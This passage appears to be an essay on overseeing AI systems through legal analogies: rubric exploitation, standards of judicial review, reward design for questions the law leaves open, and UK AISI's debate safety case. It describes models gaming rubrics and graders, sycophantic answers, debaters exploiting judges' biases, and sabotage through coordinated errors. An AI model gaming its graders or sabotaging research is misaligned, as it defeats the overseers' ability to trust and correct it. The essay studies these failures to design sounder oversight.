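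A rubric for the Sunday case might likewise give credit for discussing *Ashdown*, considering the day of signing and addressing the opposing view. The sentence "Some may object that Sundays are special, but the better view is that *Ashdown* makes the day irrelevant" could earn credit for all three without giving a reason. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes remedies such as leaving out random criteria at each training step or repairing defective rubrics before training. These should make rubrics harder to exploit, but lawyers who disagree about *Ashdown* will still disagree about how much credit a broad reading deserves.

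### AI law clerks and legal doctrine

Courts control arguments less formally, by requiring judges to justify their rulings through established doctrine. *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse, 2026) tests whether this requirement also constrains AI models that help judges. Seven models predicted the outcomes of 13 freedom-of-assembly cases at the European Court of Human Rights and gave reasons.

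| What the model received besides the facts | Change in correct outcomes |
|---|---|
| An explanation of the court's four-stage test | +2 points |
| Relevant passages from the court's guide to its case law | +7 points |
| Material from a structured map of the doctrine | +14 points |
| The passages and the map material, side by side | +17 points |
| An outline combining the two | +23 points |

Given only the facts, the models were right 73% of the time. Explaining the four-stage test improved this by too little to distinguish from chance. Requiring the form of a doctrinal argument therefore made little difference, while supplying relevant doctrine helped more.

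Even the larger gains should be interpreted cautiously. Engel and colleagues included two older models because their training data ended before the court decided any of the 13 cases. But GPT-5, whose training data extended later, wrote the combined outlines for every model. It was instructed to leave out legal conclusions, but knowledge of the decisions could still have influenced which questions and precedents it emphasised. The court also finds a violation in most of the cases it decides, so a model that leaned towards "violation" could do well without reasoning well. A combined score for the quality of the reasoning and the retrieved material only weakly predicted whether a model reached the court's result.

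The researchers worried about biased models and about lawyers who write submissions to manipulate them, but the experiment tested neither. A model that favours governments could go through all four stages and find every restriction on a protest justified. A better test would run the same facts twice, once with a brief slanted towards the protesters and once with a brief slanted towards the government, and measure whether doctrine reduced the difference in outcomes.

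### Declining to resolve a question

A system could also be designed to stop before the contested step. Nanda, Marcos and Schutz Veiga, in *When AI Should Refuse to Decide*, call this *formal irresolution*. They distinguish a model's uncertainty, which more information might remove, from a conflict in the law, which more information cannot remove. Their proposed system gives either a definite answer, a structured account of competing obligations, or a warning that it may have missed relevant law.

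Their example involves researchers who collect genetic material from the sea, partly in a coastal state's waters and partly beyond any state's jurisdiction, using an Indigenous community's traditional knowledge. A company later develops a product from the published genetic data. One treaty clearly requires states to give notice before collection, so the system can answer whether notice was required. It is less clear what the community is owed. One treaty requires benefit-sharing for traditional knowledge but doesn't extend to areas beyond national jurisdiction, while another covers those areas but doesn't settle how the two treaties relate. The system would present both sets of obligations and mark their relationship as contested.

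Dworkin could object that legal principles may resolve a conflict between texts, so the conflict doesn't show that the law has no answer. The output would still be useful because it shows the reader where an argument is needed, but an overseer would have to check the system's reasons for stopping.

A more immediate problem is that the system can't report a conflict between provisions if it misses one of them. Nanda and colleagues encoded 377 treaty provisions by who owes what to whom and tested four models on 15 questions. The best model found only 53% of the relevant provisions. If it had an independent 53% chance of finding each of two conflicting provisions, it would find both only 28% of the time. About half the time, it would find just one and might present a contested question as settled. The real risk may be higher, because the models tended to miss obligations that depend on several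 overlapping conditions. Nanda and colleagues propose following cross-references between provisions to find some of the missing ones, and presenting every list as potentially incomplete.

Complete retrieval still wouldn't be enough for Tom's question. The system looks for provisions that impose incompatible duties, but the Sunday dispute involves only one provision, whose key word Tom and Tim understand differently. The system could find that provision, find no other that conflicts with it, and classify the question as settled.

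## Which standard to hold an argued answer to

Whether a system calls Tom's question settled or open, the overseer has to decide what counts as a good enough answer. Appeal courts have a similar problem when they review someone else's decision. They have to change some rulings or nobody would bother to appeal, but the first trial would hardly matter if they changed every ruling they would have decided differently. They therefore use standards of review, which are rules about how far a reviewing court may substitute its own judgment for the first decision-maker's.

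### How courts review one another

The Writing Center at GULC's *Identifying and Understanding Standards of Review* (2019), a handout for law students at Georgetown University, arranges the American standards on a scale from no deference to complete deference. Lawyers learn these three first:

| Kind of question | Standard | When the reviewing court reverses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Fresh review (*de novo*) | It reads the law differently | Does "sacrilegious" cover the day of signing? |
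| Fact | Clear error | It is firmly convinced that the trial judge made a mistake | If the contract had no date, on which day did Tom and Tim sign it? |
| Discretion | Abuse of discretion | The trial judge made a legal error, ignored a relevant factor or relied on an irrelevant one | Should Tim's lawyer get two more weeks to search the legislative record? |

The differences reflect which court is better placed to answer each kind of question. A trial judge watches the witnesses and runs the case from day to day. Appeal judges sit in panels, which should make errors of judgment less likely, and their rulings on the law guide later cases. If the trial judge held that the day of signing is irrelevant, the appeal court would interpret the statute afresh and give that holding no weight.

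The U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City, North Carolina* (1985) shows how much more freedom a trial judge has over facts. A committee of four men and one woman chose a 24-year-old man with a degree in physical education as a city's recreation director over a 39-year-old schoolteacher, the only woman among eight applicants. The trial judge found that she was better qualified and that the men on the committee were biased. Part of the evidence of bias was that the committee had asked only her whether her spouse approved. The woman on the committee admitted commenting to the successful applicant about his new bride, but the judge took this as a sarcastic aside rather than a real question.

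An appeal court reviewed the same evidence and disagreed with the trial judge's finding. The U.S. Supreme Court restored the finding, because a choice between "two permissible views of the evidence" can't be a clear error. It added that this holds even when the evidence is documents, which an appeal judge can read as well as the trial judge can.

Appeal courts check discretionary choices differently. If the trial judge refused the extra two weeks because Tim's lawyer had already had a year, an appeal court would probably uphold the refusal, even if its judges would have been more generous. It would reverse the refusal if the trial judge had acted out of dislike for the lawyer.

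An AI system may know more about a question than its overseer, much as a trial judge knows more about a case than an appeal court does. But appeal courts defer to trial judges partly because they expect them to have no stake in who wins. A model trained to win an evaluator's approval has something like a stake, so its greater knowledge is a weaker reason to defer to it.

### The dispute over a single best meaning

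For forty years, American courts made a large exception to fresh review when a statute was unclear and a government agency administered it. The exception came from *Chevron* (1984), a case about a law that required permits for building or modifying "stationary sources" of air pollution. A source could mean each piece of equipment or a whole plant. The agency chose the whole plant, which let a factory avoid the permit by offsetting new emissions from one machine with cuts from another. The Supreme Court found that Congress had not settled the point, and it accepted the agency's reading because it was permissible, whether or not the judges would have chosen it.

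The U.S. Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* overruled *Chevron* in 2024. The majority wrote that statutes must "have a single, best meaning" and that "if it is not the best, it is not permissible". Their main argument goes roughly like this:

1. Courts often interpret unclear statutes in cases that involve no agency.
2. In those cases they use every tool they have to find the best reading, and don't announce that the law has run out.
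3. A statute doesn't change its meaning when an agency turns up.
4. So there is a best reading in agency cases too, and the court has to find it.

Justice Kagan, in dissent, gave examples of statutes for which this is hard to believe. Congress told officials to achieve "substantial restoration of the natural quiet" in Grand Canyon National Park, where sightseeing aircraft were making a lot of noise. Someone had to decide how much of the park must be quiet, and for how many hours a day. Kagan thought Congress had not chosen among the reasonable readings, and that agencies were better equipped than courts to make the choice because it was a policy trade-off.

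Capps reads this as a dispute about whether the law ever leaves a question unanswered, with the majority holding that, at least for statutes, it doesn't. The second step of the majority's argument does little to support this. A court that must give judgment will always arrive at a reading, whether it finds that reading in the law or creates it, so the practice fits Hart's view as well as Dworkin's.

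The majority also argued that nobody knows how unclear a statute must be to count as ambiguous, so one judge might see ambiguity everywhere and another might never find any. Kagan replied that courts rely on ambiguity all the time, for example when they read an unclear contract against the party who drafted it. She also cited a study in which judges agreed more under *Chevron* than under fresh review. The majority answered that judges will agree more under a rule that usually lets the agency win, which doesn't show that they agree about which statutes are ambiguous. That is a fair answer. In AI oversight too, a lenient marking standard will raise agreement among graders without making them better at telling open questions from settled ones.

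The two sides are closer than they sound. The U.S. Supreme Court kept deferential review for agencies' findings of fact and policy choices. It also accepted that a statute can leave a choice to an agency, often with a word like "appropriate" or "reasonable". The court then decides the limits of that choice and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. So the majority accepts that there can be a range of lawful answers, but not that unclear wording is enough to create one. An agency's view can still persuade a court without binding it. *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (Mulvey and Pepson, 2026) lists questions that the decision left open, including whether the "independent judgment" it requires is the same as fresh review.

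### Deferring only when the law runs out

Agencies also interpret their own regulations, and there the older kind of deference survived in a stricter form. One dispute was about whether police captains were "subject to" pay deductions. Four appeal courts thought they were if a police manual said so, even if the department had never docked anyone's pay. Two others thought that deductions had to be a realistic possibility in practice. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) set out when a court should accept the agency's answer to a question like this:

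1. The court first uses all the ordinary tools of interpretation, including the regulation's text, structure, history and purpose.
2. If only one reasonable reading is left, the court applies it, however strongly the agency prefers another.
3. If several are left, the agency's reading must be one of them.
4. The reading must also be the agency's official position, draw on its expertise and reflect its "fair and considered judgment".

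The Court defers to agencies because, in its view, the law sometimes doesn't settle a question and leaves a policy choice that an agency is better suited to make than a court. Capps points out that the doctrine can survive only if that sometimes happens. If regulations always have a single best meaning, as the *Loper Bright* majority says statutes do, no court should ever get past the second step.

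The fourth step is useful to an overseer whatever one thinks about that. It rules out deference to a "convenient litigating position", meaning a reading the agency adopted to defend itself in a lawsuit. Any reading offered by an AI debater assigned to argue for Tom is a litigating position. Its arguments may be good, but the judge shouldn't give them extra weight just because the system knows a lot of law.

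### Five things an overseer could demand

An overseer of AI work can choose from more standards than an appeal court can, because the overseer can also grade an answer as a forecast or compare it with what a better-informed judge would say.

| Demand | What the overseer checks | Errors it catches | What a model trained on it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one right answer | The conclusion, against an answer key or the judge's own best reading | Every wrong conclusion, if the key is right | To agree with whoever wrote the key |
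| The verdict of an ideally informed judge | Whether the verdict survives new sources, new objections and a change of judge | Missing sources and known biases | To deal with objections early, and to exploit any bias that all the judges share |
| An answer within the defensible range | Whether competent lawyers would accept the result as lawful | Unlawful results and readings nobody could defend | To stay inside the range, but not to find the stronger side |
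| A correct prediction of the court | The forecast, against the ruling | Overconfidence and ignorance of how courts behave | How the court behaves, prejudices included |
| An answer reached by a fair procedure | Whether the system researched both sides, considered the relevant factors and gave reasons | One-sided research and skipped steps | To leave a record that looks fair |

Demanding the one right answer works well for the Wednesday contract, because any competent lawyer could write the answer key. For the Sunday contract, the key would be somebody's opinion. If 60% of graders favour "valid" and the rest favour "invalid", a model that always writes "valid" gets 60% of the marks, while one that writes "the better view is probably that it is valid, but a court could go either way" may get none. Someone who accepts the right-answer thesis can still object to this marking, since the thesis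 doesn't imply that the graders know the right answer.

An overseer can't consult an ideally informed judge, but can test whether a verdict changes as the real judge becomes better informed. UK AISI's safety argument for debate relies on a similar idea. It is based on a hypothetical process, M, that produces every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge assess every path through them. Running M would take far too much computation, and debate is supposed to reach the same verdicts by following a single path. The safety argument therefore also depends on M's verdicts being mostly true, but running M in full wouldn't remove a bias that all the judges share. One commenter on the argument asked whether even the full process would find the truth in the cases people care about. In Tom's case, M would certainly turn up the committee report, but it's much less clear that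 it would settle how broadly to read *Ashdown*.

A forecast is the easiest of the five to mark without arguing about the law, because the ruling is on record. The overseer can also reward honest probabilities. Suppose the result counts as 1 if the court enforces the contract and 0 if it doesn't, and the penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and the result. If a model estimates a 70% chance of enforcement, its expected penalty is 0.21 for forecasting 70% and 0.30 for forecasting 100%. Its expected penalty is lowest when it reports its actual estimate. But many disputes never produce a ruling, and a model can predict some rulings without understanding the dispute. For example, if appeal courts upheld 90% of discretionary decisions, a model that always predicted "upheld" would be right 90% of the time.

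The fair procedure standard is roughly what courts apply when they review discretionary decisions. It suits an overseer who can't judge the answer itself but can see whether the system looked for cases on Tim's side. Its weakness is that the reasons a system writes down may not be the ones that produced its answer.

Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, argues that this is also true of conscientious human judges. They are sometimes unsure what they ought to do, even when they know all the facts, and a rational response to that uncertainty may not appear in the opinion. Suppose a court judge thinks it 60% likely that only the thing promised matters, which would make Tom's contract valid, and 40% likely that the day matters too. She thinks that wrongly enforcing the contract would be much worse (a loss of 10) than wrongly refusing to (a loss of 2). Enforcing it then has an expected loss of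 0.4 × 10 = 4, and refusing has one of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. So she refuses, and writes an opinion based on the view of the law that she thinks is less likely to be right. This isn't a foolish way to decide, though it assumes that one can compare losses across rival views of what the law requires, which is open to dispute.

Cox takes this as a warning to people who build automated decision-makers, who usually have to fix an objective in advance. Simply picking one ignores how much is at stake if it's the wrong one. An overseer choosing among the five demands has the same problem. Marking the legal conclusion, the forecast and the research separately would let people see where the marks differ, but training eventually needs a single reward, so somebody still has to choose the weights.

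### When the judge has a favourite

Accepting any answer within the defensible range works only if the judge treats those answers alike. Even a slight preference for some of them can have a large effect in training.

Suppose "valid" and "invalid" are both defensible, and a judge gives each a mark of about 1 but adds 0.05 for "valid", perhaps without noticing. A common form of reinforcement learning also penalises a model for moving away from its original behaviour, with a strength β. At the optimum, the odds between the two answers are:

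new odds = old odds × e^(difference in reward ÷ β)

If the model started at even odds and β is 0.01, the new odds are e⁵, or about 148 to 1. The trained model now answers "valid" more than 99% of the time, even though the judge rated the two answers almost equally good.

In *Anderson*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that an appeal court can't reverse a finding of fact just because it would have decided the case differently. An overseer could apply the same rule by giving defensible answers a plain pass. It could also test whether judges favor one side by giving them equally good memos for each side of many open questions and comparing the marks.

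Removing the preference from the reward doesn't make the model neutral. With equal rewards, the formula leaves the odds unchanged, so a model that leaned four to one towards Tom before training will still do so afterwards. If the same model advises thousands of people, that lean starts to look like a policy on Sunday contracts that nobody adopted. Kagan complained in *Loper Bright* that judges who fill gaps in statutes make policy without answering to voters, and whoever trains the model is less able to defend the choice than a court is. For open questions, it would be better to require the model to say that the other ruling is also lawful and to give the best case for it.

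### Who decides that a question is open

All of this depends on correctly classing the question as open, and whoever benefits from that classification is poorly placed to make it. Under *Chevron*, an agency had more freedom if a statute was ambiguous, and in *Kisor* the court insisted on deciding for itself whether a regulation was ambiguous. A model that passes with any defensible answer also has more freedom if the question counts as open.

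Lawyers exploit the same kind of choice. A handout from the Writing Center at GULC advises someone who lost at trial to describe the ruling as a mistake of law if possible, because the appeal court will then decide the question afresh. The winner would rather call it a question of fact. The handout calls questions that mix law and fact "a terrific opportunity" to argue for whichever standard helps the client. This is respectable advocacy before a court that hears from both sides, but it would be a problem if the system that wrote the memo also chose how strictly to mark it.

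A simple marking scheme can lead a model to call settled law open or open law settled. Suppose a correct definite answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and "the law leaves this open" earns *c*, whether or not it is true. The model then does better on average by answering "open" whenever its confidence in its best definite answer is below *c*. If *c* is 0.6, a model that is 55% sure of a filing deadline will call the deadline an open legal question, although anyone could look it up. If *c* is 0, the model will never call anything open. Adjusting *c* only reduces one kind of false report by increasing the other, because the scheme rewards answering "open" when the model is unsure rather than when the law is unsettled.

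It helps to grade "open" as a claim that can be right or wrong. Suppose "open" earns 1 point only if a panel of lawyers has classed the question as open, and a definite answer earns 1 point only if it is correct and the question is not open. A model might assign a 30% probability to the panel having classed the question as open and, if it didn't, a 90% probability to the answer being "valid". Its expected score is 0.30 for "open" and 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 for "valid", so it has no incentive to answer "open" just because it is uncertain.

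The panel will have trouble deciding how much disagreement makes a question open, and the *Loper Bright* majority made the same complaint about ambiguity. The overseer can avoid a cut-off by asking the model to estimate what share of competent lawyers would say that a court could lawfully rule either way, and comparing the estimate with a survey. The survey measures professional opinion, which isn't quite the same as the state of the law, but the model can't easily influence it.

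The overseer could also borrow a rule from *Kisor*, where the U.S. Supreme Court said that a judge can't declare a regulation ambiguous just because it looked impenetrable on first reading. A model that says a question is open should have to show which sources it searched, which readings remain plausible and why it couldn't choose between them using the usual methods. It should also say which readings it ruled out, since those methods usually eliminate some even when they don't settle the question.

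Pressure to please works in the opposite direction. Tom's lawyer hopes to hear that the contract is valid, and a judge who shares that hope may reward a confident memo. One test is to have Tom's lawyer and Tim's lawyer put the same question to the model separately. If each gets the answer that the law is clearly on their side, the model is producing the answers they hope for. If both get the answer that the question is open, the overseer should also try the Wednesday contract, to check that the model doesn't give that answer to every question.

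The *Loper Bright* majority would avoid the problem by denying that such open questions exist. This would appeal to an overseer because a model can't gain by claiming ambiguity if every question has one best answer. But the judge would then have to grade the answer to every hard question against their own view of the best reading, and the preference that turned even odds into 148 to 1 would produce a much larger difference in reward.

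### Research proposals and safety arguments

Much of the work that AI developers want to oversee is research, where questions are settled differently than in law. A final court can settle Tom's question by ruling on it, and the ruling partly determines what the answer is. If the court enforces the contract, Tom can collect his money, and lower courts will follow the ruling even if most law professors think it was wrong.

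Announcing a research result doesn't make it true, but experiments can often test it. UK AISI has in mind tasks such as improving a method for making a model forget something, each of which might take a person one to three weeks. An overseer can argue about a proposal for such a task beforehand and measure the forgetting afterwards. The experiment won't show whether the project was a better use of the computers than rival projects, since nobody ran those, so the overseer still has to judge that part of the proposal by argument.

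The proposed checks on finished papers are similarly mixed. A version of the model would hold several debates on questions such as whether a paper contains untrue claims and whether it is informative, and the developers would use the paper only if it passed them all. Answering the first question often means checking code and data, while the second depends on what the reader needed to know. UK AISI acknowledges that a paper whose claims are all true might still mislead in ways these questions don't catch.

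Safety arguments are harder. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In UK AISI's version, each claim rests on narrower claims or on evidence, and the authors list *defeaters*, which are possibilities that would undermine the evidence if they were true. The case for a system trained by debate has four main claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
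2. A system that plays the game well gives wrong answers at most a small fraction of the time.
3. Continued training keeps that fraction small while people are using the system.
4. So few wrong answers can't add up to a disaster.

The last claim depends on how many errors it would take to cause a disaster. A system that takes 1,000 actions with a 1% error rate will make about 10 errors. That is tolerable if sabotaging a research project takes 50 coordinated errors, but alarming if it takes three. UK AISI assumes the worst about what each error does, and proposes wiping the system's data centre between tasks so that errors can't accumulate. But experts estimate how many errors sabotage would take by imagining attacks, so the estimate is an argued claim too. An attack that nobody imagined would be a missing objection, like the committee report.

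A regulator's approval would settle whether the developer may use the system, but it wouldn't make the system safe, whereas a court's ruling does make a contract enforceable. The most direct test of the system's safety would be to use it, but the safety case is supposed to come before that.

An overseer shouldn't accept a safety argument merely because it is defensible. A court has to rule on Tom's contract even if competent lawyers disagree, and either ruling may be lawful, but a developer can usually wait if competent researchers disagree about whether a powerful system is safe. An open question should therefore count against using the system, though this gives a sycophantic model an incentive to call the question settled. UK AISI, by contrast, says the argument in its own safety case isn't very strong with current techniques.

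### Philosophical questions

Philosophy has no final authority and few experiments to settle its disputes. UK AISI excludes value judgments from its safety case, but Wei Dai, who has written for many years about decision theory and AI safety, doubted in the comments that this keeps philosophy out. In a debate, human judges, or models imitating them, may face questions unlike any they have considered. Dai thinks people handle such questions by doing philosophy, which is slow and may be hard for a machine to learn. A judge without time for it may give a confused answer, or a debater may find an unfamiliar argument that works on the judge like a jailbreak.

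Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate and now at the institute, broadly agreed with the concern. He suggested turning parts of a subject into formal rules, using human judgment to check the rules on familiar questions, and then relying less on people for the rest. Dai replied that there is no quick way to become confident in such rules. Several formal theories in philosophy looked good at first but turned out to have flaws, including Solomonoff induction, a mathematical account of how to learn from evidence, and theories of rational choice.

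Irving compared these theories to Newtonian physics, which is wrong but still works over a large range. Suppose people have only the older theory, while AI systems have found a better one that people can't check. Oversight might still establish that a question lies outside the older theory's reliable range and leave it unanswered. People would lose the better theory's answers to those questions, but they wouldn't be misled. Irving admitted that this is acceptable only if lacking those answers doesn't harm people, as it might if several AI systems were competing.

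Dai was not reassured, because people can see that a philosophical theory goes wrong on some questions without being able to say where it can be trusted. Dai also worried that philosophers' conclusions depend heavily on their starting points, since people accept mistaken ideas and are then hard to talk out of them. Philosophers left to themselves may still make progress, but Dai doubted that they would under much pressure from systems optimising for agreement. This seems the stronger part of the objection, because training on a judge's verdicts creates that kind of pressure.

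The institute's follow-up post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, addresses part of this. As Irving described it to Dai, the approach assumes that people are right most of the time on a natural range of questions, and looks for methods that report uncertainty when a debate leads too far from that range. UK AISI also mentions letting debaters block questions on which they expect human judges to be biased. This resembles *Kisor*, except that human judgment runs out instead of the law, and it raises the same problem of who decides. A losing debater has a reason to say that the judge is biased. People can also be biased on familiar questions. The federal judges who seem to have favoured a sympathetic defendant were doing their ordinary work, so a test for unfamiliar questions wouldn't have flagged their bias.

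Another commenter thought that Dai had treated two different problems as one. Some questions have a true answer that takes a lot of work to find, and these cause trouble in technical subjects as well as philosophy. Others have no true answer, so people can only deliberate about what they want. The commenter put ethics and decision theory in the second group and concluded that they have little to do with whether debate works.

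This is much like the disagreement between Dworkin and Hart, but about ethics instead of law. If the commenter is right, an overseer who marks moral answers as correct or incorrect is rewarding a preference. But many philosophers think ethical questions have true answers. Sorting questions by whether they have true answers therefore means taking a philosophical position, and an overseer who leaves the sorting to the AI system lets it answer one of the disputed questions.

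Irving was more hopeful about finding the limits of a theory than about replacing it. The limits of Newtonian physics showed up long before relativity and quantum mechanics, and decision theorists already have games in which the older theories seem to fail. But physicists could find those limits by measurement. Whether a theory of rational choice fails in one of these games depends on what a rational player should do in it, and decision theorists disagree about that too.
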